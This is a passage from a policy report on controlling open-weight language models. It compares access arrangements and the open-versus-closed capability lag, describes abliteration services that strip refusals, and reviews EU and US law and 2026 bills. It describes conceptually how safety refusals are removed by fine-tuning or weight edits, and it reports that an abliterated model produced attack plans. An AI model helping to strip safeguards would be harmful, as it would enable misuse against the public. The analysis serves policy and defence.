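Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries. This can make it hard to tell who introduced a harmful behaviour, let alone who should fix it.

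Governments can also force a provider to withdraw a model. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the Trump administration imposed export controls in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to end public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A legal technology firm sued, and the Commerce Department fully rescinded the controls at the end of the month. No order could have had the same effect on a model that people had already downloaded. Whether that is good depends on whether the withdrawal was justified, but businesses that rely on a model have reason to value a copy that nobody can take away.

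Several arrangements fall between an ordinary API and a full open-weight release. In each, it matters who can change the model and who can withdraw it.

| Arrangement | Who can change the weights | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | The provider | The provider |
| Fine-tuning through an API | The provider, and customers within set limits | The provider |
| Hosted trial before an open release | The developer | The developer, until it publishes the weights |
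| Stolen weights | The developer and the thief, each on their own copies | The developer, but only from its own servers |
| Altered open-weight model on a company's API | The host, and anyone else with the original weights | The host can end its own service, but others can start new ones |
| Open-weight release | Anyone | Nobody |

### Fine-tuning services and staged releases

Customers who fine-tune a model through an API can remove its refusals, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But their altered version stayed on OpenAI's servers, where the company could delete it or filter its answers.

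Fine-tuning services are much closer to an ordinary API than to an open release, provided that the provider checks the customised models. It needs to test each model as well as screen the training data, because even harmless examples can weaken refusals. It can repeat the tests when it learns of a new problem. Deleting a model stops future answers, but the customer keeps any text the model has already produced.

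In a staged release, the developer offers partial access before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues see this as a chance to watch for unexpected uses and to change the safeguards or the release plan. The delay is worthwhile if

p × H > B

where p is the chance that the trial reveals a serious problem in time, H is the harm the developer can then avoid, and B is the benefit lost by waiting. For a hosted model, H is often small, because the developer could fix the problem after launch anyway. It is larger for an open-weight model, since every copy released with the problem can remain in use.

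A hosted trial only shows how people use a model while its safeguards are in place, so it can't replace worst-case testing. Publishing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, is less cautious than a hosted trial because the developer loses control of each version once it is public.

### Stolen and leaked weights

A provider loses control of an API-only model if the weights leak. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Sharing weights with a trusted group is riskier than giving the same group access to a hosted model, because one careless or dishonest recipient can make the weights public.

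A thief might instead keep the weights secret. Fewer people could then misuse the model, but the developer might not know that anyone had taken it. Either way, the thief can run the model without the provider's filters and remove its refusals with the methods used on open-weight models.

Tamper resistance could therefore be useful for hosted models too. Decoy directions and AMRA both fail if an attacker has the unprotected weights, but a thief who stole only the defended version would still have to overcome the defence. This would help only if the developer kept the two versions separately.

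### Altered models behind an API

A company can also take an open-weight model, remove its refusals and sell access to the result. Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto also known as Abliteration.ai, launched such a service for GLM-5.3 on 31 August 2026 (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Z.ai had released the original model only that month.

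Customers don't need hardware that can run a large model or the skill to edit its weights. Lin and colleagues describe illicit services of this kind, which run on models without safeguards and help customers write phishing emails and exploit code.

Abliteration.ai argues that defenders need unrestricted models because they have to reproduce an attack to prepare for it. Devon, one of its founders, wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The intended uses include offensive security work and testing AI agents. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, likens abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them to cause harm.

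Some security companies value models without refusals for advanced simulated attacks, while others prefer to fine-tune an existing model. David and Gervais's experiments support fine-tuning, since training on legitimate security work improved small models far more than removing their refusals did. But a refusal can stop a defender from testing a particular attack, and a larger model may already have the necessary skill.

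The argument about defenders is a good reason to give defenders access, but a weaker reason to sell access to anyone. A host could check who its customers are, as providers of restricted models do. SC Media reports that Abliteration has no robust identity verification yet, though it is working on measures to prevent violence. The company also offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own rules.

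Abliteration could control misuse in most of the ways other API providers do, including by filtering requests, closing accounts and shutting the service down. But its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises "zero retention by default". This protects customers' confidential data, but the company would normally have no stored conversations to examine if it later suspected misuse.

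In October the company launched a cheaper version at what Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, called the worst possible time. That week, researchers had disclosed two major vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. Both attackers and defenders rushing to protect their sites could have used the service, though the timing isn't evidence that either did.

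Closing Abliteration would remove a convenient way to use an altered GLM-5.3, which might deter some people. It would not affect the original weights, so another company could offer the same service.

### How long a capability stays behind an API

A provider can limit who uses a dangerous capability only until an open-weight model has it too. If a closed model first shows the capability at time t, and open models lag by L, then

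end of exclusive control ≈ t + L

After that, the provider can still refuse its own customers, but those customers can go elsewhere. Distillation may shorten the lag, and a developer can lengthen it by publishing its weights later.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Later entries in its *Open-weight models* (2026) include a separate estimate for cyber abilities.

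The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured the lag in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) uses 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. It also uses simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out a long attack on its own. One network has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours.

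| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Cyber ability, models released from January to September | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
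| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

AISI concluded that the cyber gap had narrowed since 2025. Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's new range, but it comes from a different model and different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

The lag for any one model is uncertain. Epoch scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Those scores put Kimi at least five months behind, but the confidence intervals are about 148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini, so the two could easily be level or much further apart.

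Public benchmarks might also overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If that applied to Epoch's estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. However, private testers often use outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a poor host can make an open model look worse than it is.

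AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders. In June, Representative Andy Ogles told a House hearing that the most advanced model had gone to roughly 50 large companies so that they could fix flaws before adversaries found them (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Such restricted access helps only if those companies finish their repairs before the same ability is available without restrictions. Organisations outside the group may have to wait for software updates and install them by then too.

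Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since AISI began testing. AISI warns against using earlier lags to predict when open models will match them, because those lags don't show whether open models will reproduce the recent jumps. A lag of four to seven months would predict open models of similar ability between August and November. Epoch's estimate supports the warning. It puts GLM-5.3, released in August, six to seven months behind closed models, at roughly their level in January or February, before either jump.

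The lag also varies with the difficulty of the task. The UK and US institutes jointly tested Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, on 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models. K3 didn't refuse to help with offensive tasks, so an attacker wouldn't need to remove its refusals for this purpose.

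An open-weight model can be dangerous before it matches frontier models. In October, Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either of two Claude models. The cheapest model was the weakest on that test, but an attacker could afford many more attempts with it.

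AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may slightly underestimate what they can do.

### What hosting platforms can do

Sites that distribute weights can't recall a model, but they can make it harder to find. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party summary, Hugging Face bans sexual material involving minors and content that breaks the law. Before uploading, users must take steps to reduce the risk that others will use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content, suspend accounts, and restrict models case by case when they don't clearly break a listed rule.

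That discretion lets the company act on abliterated models, but it leaves uploaders without guidance on what to expect. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker questioned how Hugging Face was applying its policy, given how many altered models it still hosted. He considers the question more pressing now that Nvidia has bought the company.

According to WXXI News, the International AI Safety Report, a review commissioned by the British government, suggests that platforms could limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. This would cover a model advertised for fraud or hacking. It fits general-purpose abliterated models less well, because removing refusals makes a model comply with many kinds of requests, including legitimate ones. A platform could instead restrict any model that answers most harmful requests, but it would have to test uploads and would also restrict models that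 never refused in the first place.

Hugging Face works with the company Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a publication by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The scans protect people who download models against infected files, but don't prevent them from misusing a model whose file is safe.

Determined users can also move models between platforms. In May 2025 another site, Civitai, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment processors. Some people had used such models to make pornography without the subjects' consent. Users downloaded the models before the ban took effect and put about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Weidmann is similarly preparing to keep his abliteration tool available if platforms take altered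 models down.

Takedowns would limit casual use more if the large platforms shared their decisions, and especially if they acted before a model had spread.

### EU rules for people who modify a model

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and someone who modifies such a model can become a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this normally happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The new provider's duties then cover only the modification.

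Removing refusals takes far less. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

so when someone fine-tunes all of a model's weights, the ratio of tokens gives the share of the original computation. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks used about 300 million tokens on models that had learned from 550 billion. That is about 0.05%, some 600 times below the Commission's threshold. Removing refusals usually takes less training still, or none if someone edits the weights directly.

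A person who publishes an abliterated model will almost never take on a model provider's duties under this test. Criminal law still applies to what they do with it, and a company that builds a product on the model may have separate duties under the Act's rules for AI systems.

The Act applies more easily to the original developer. It exempts freely licensed open-weight models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Epoch's estimates for gpt-oss-120b (4.9 × 10²⁴ operations) and Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴) are both below that threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Unless it does, a developer that learns to train capable models with less compute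 can avoid the strictest duties even if its models become more dangerous.

### US law in force

No general federal law requires developers to test an open-weight model or get permission before publishing it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026). An agreement that technology executives signed at the White House in September also relies on companies policing themselves (Wright, *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, 2026).

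The government can act against a particular model, as it did with the June export controls. Those controls worked because Anthropic could cut off access. Similar controls on an open-weight model would have to come before its release to have much effect.

Some states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights.

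The law doesn't forbid open release or require refusals that survive tampering. Epoch estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took about a twentieth of the computation that would bring a model within the law's scope. Editing an existing model also takes too little computation to make someone a frontier developer. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, also lists a frontier safety law in Illinois.

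### What Congress did about altered models in 2026

In April 2026, members of the House tried altered models at a closed briefing that NCITE, the counterterrorism research centre, held with the Homeland Security Committee. The ordinary version of a model refused to plan an attack on a public event, while the abliterated version produced detailed instructions, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială poate fi manipulată pentru a planifica atacuri teroriste* (2026), a Romanian account of Politico's reporting. Representative Ogles said afterwards that he was frightened by how easy such software was to get. The altered model's answer isn't evidence that its instructions would work.

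The main bills that followed target large developers or Chinese models. All four in the table were still proposals at the start of December.

| Bill | Introduced | What it would require | Likely effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July | Risk plans, incident reports and independent review for frontier developers | More scrutiny of the largest models before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July | The ability to slow, suspend or shut down the most advanced models | Could prevent open release of any model it covers |
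| CHINA FIREWALL Act | October | A ban on Chinese open-weight models on government devices, and on agencies buying software that relies on them | Less government use, but no change in public availability |
| American AI Security Act | November | A review by the National Security Agency (NSA) before release or after substantial modification | A chance to find dangers before anyone can download the weights |

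The AI Kill Switch Act conflicts most directly with open release, because a developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems trained with over $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Many developers of open-weight models would fall below at least one threshold. For those above both, the shutdown requirement might amount to a ban on publishing their best models, although the bill's sponsors presented it as a response to AI systems that escape human control.

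The American AI Security Act handles irreversibility better because it would require the review before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. A review of open weights would be informative only if the NSA also tested the model with its refusals removed. The bill would be much harder to apply to an anonymous person who alters a model after its release.

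Much of Congress's other work concerned where models come from. The Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China investigated the spread of Chinese models, and in November their chairmen called for a ban on using them in federal systems and sensitive infrastructure, according to agency reports in Al-Ahed News' *US Lawmakers Push to Ban Chinese AI Models in Federal Systems*. Such a ban could protect agencies from hidden flaws, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using an altered Chinese model, and it wouldn't cover altered American models. Wright argues that fears about open-weight models stem at least as much from competition in AI as from safety.

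Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without her Republican co-author. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.
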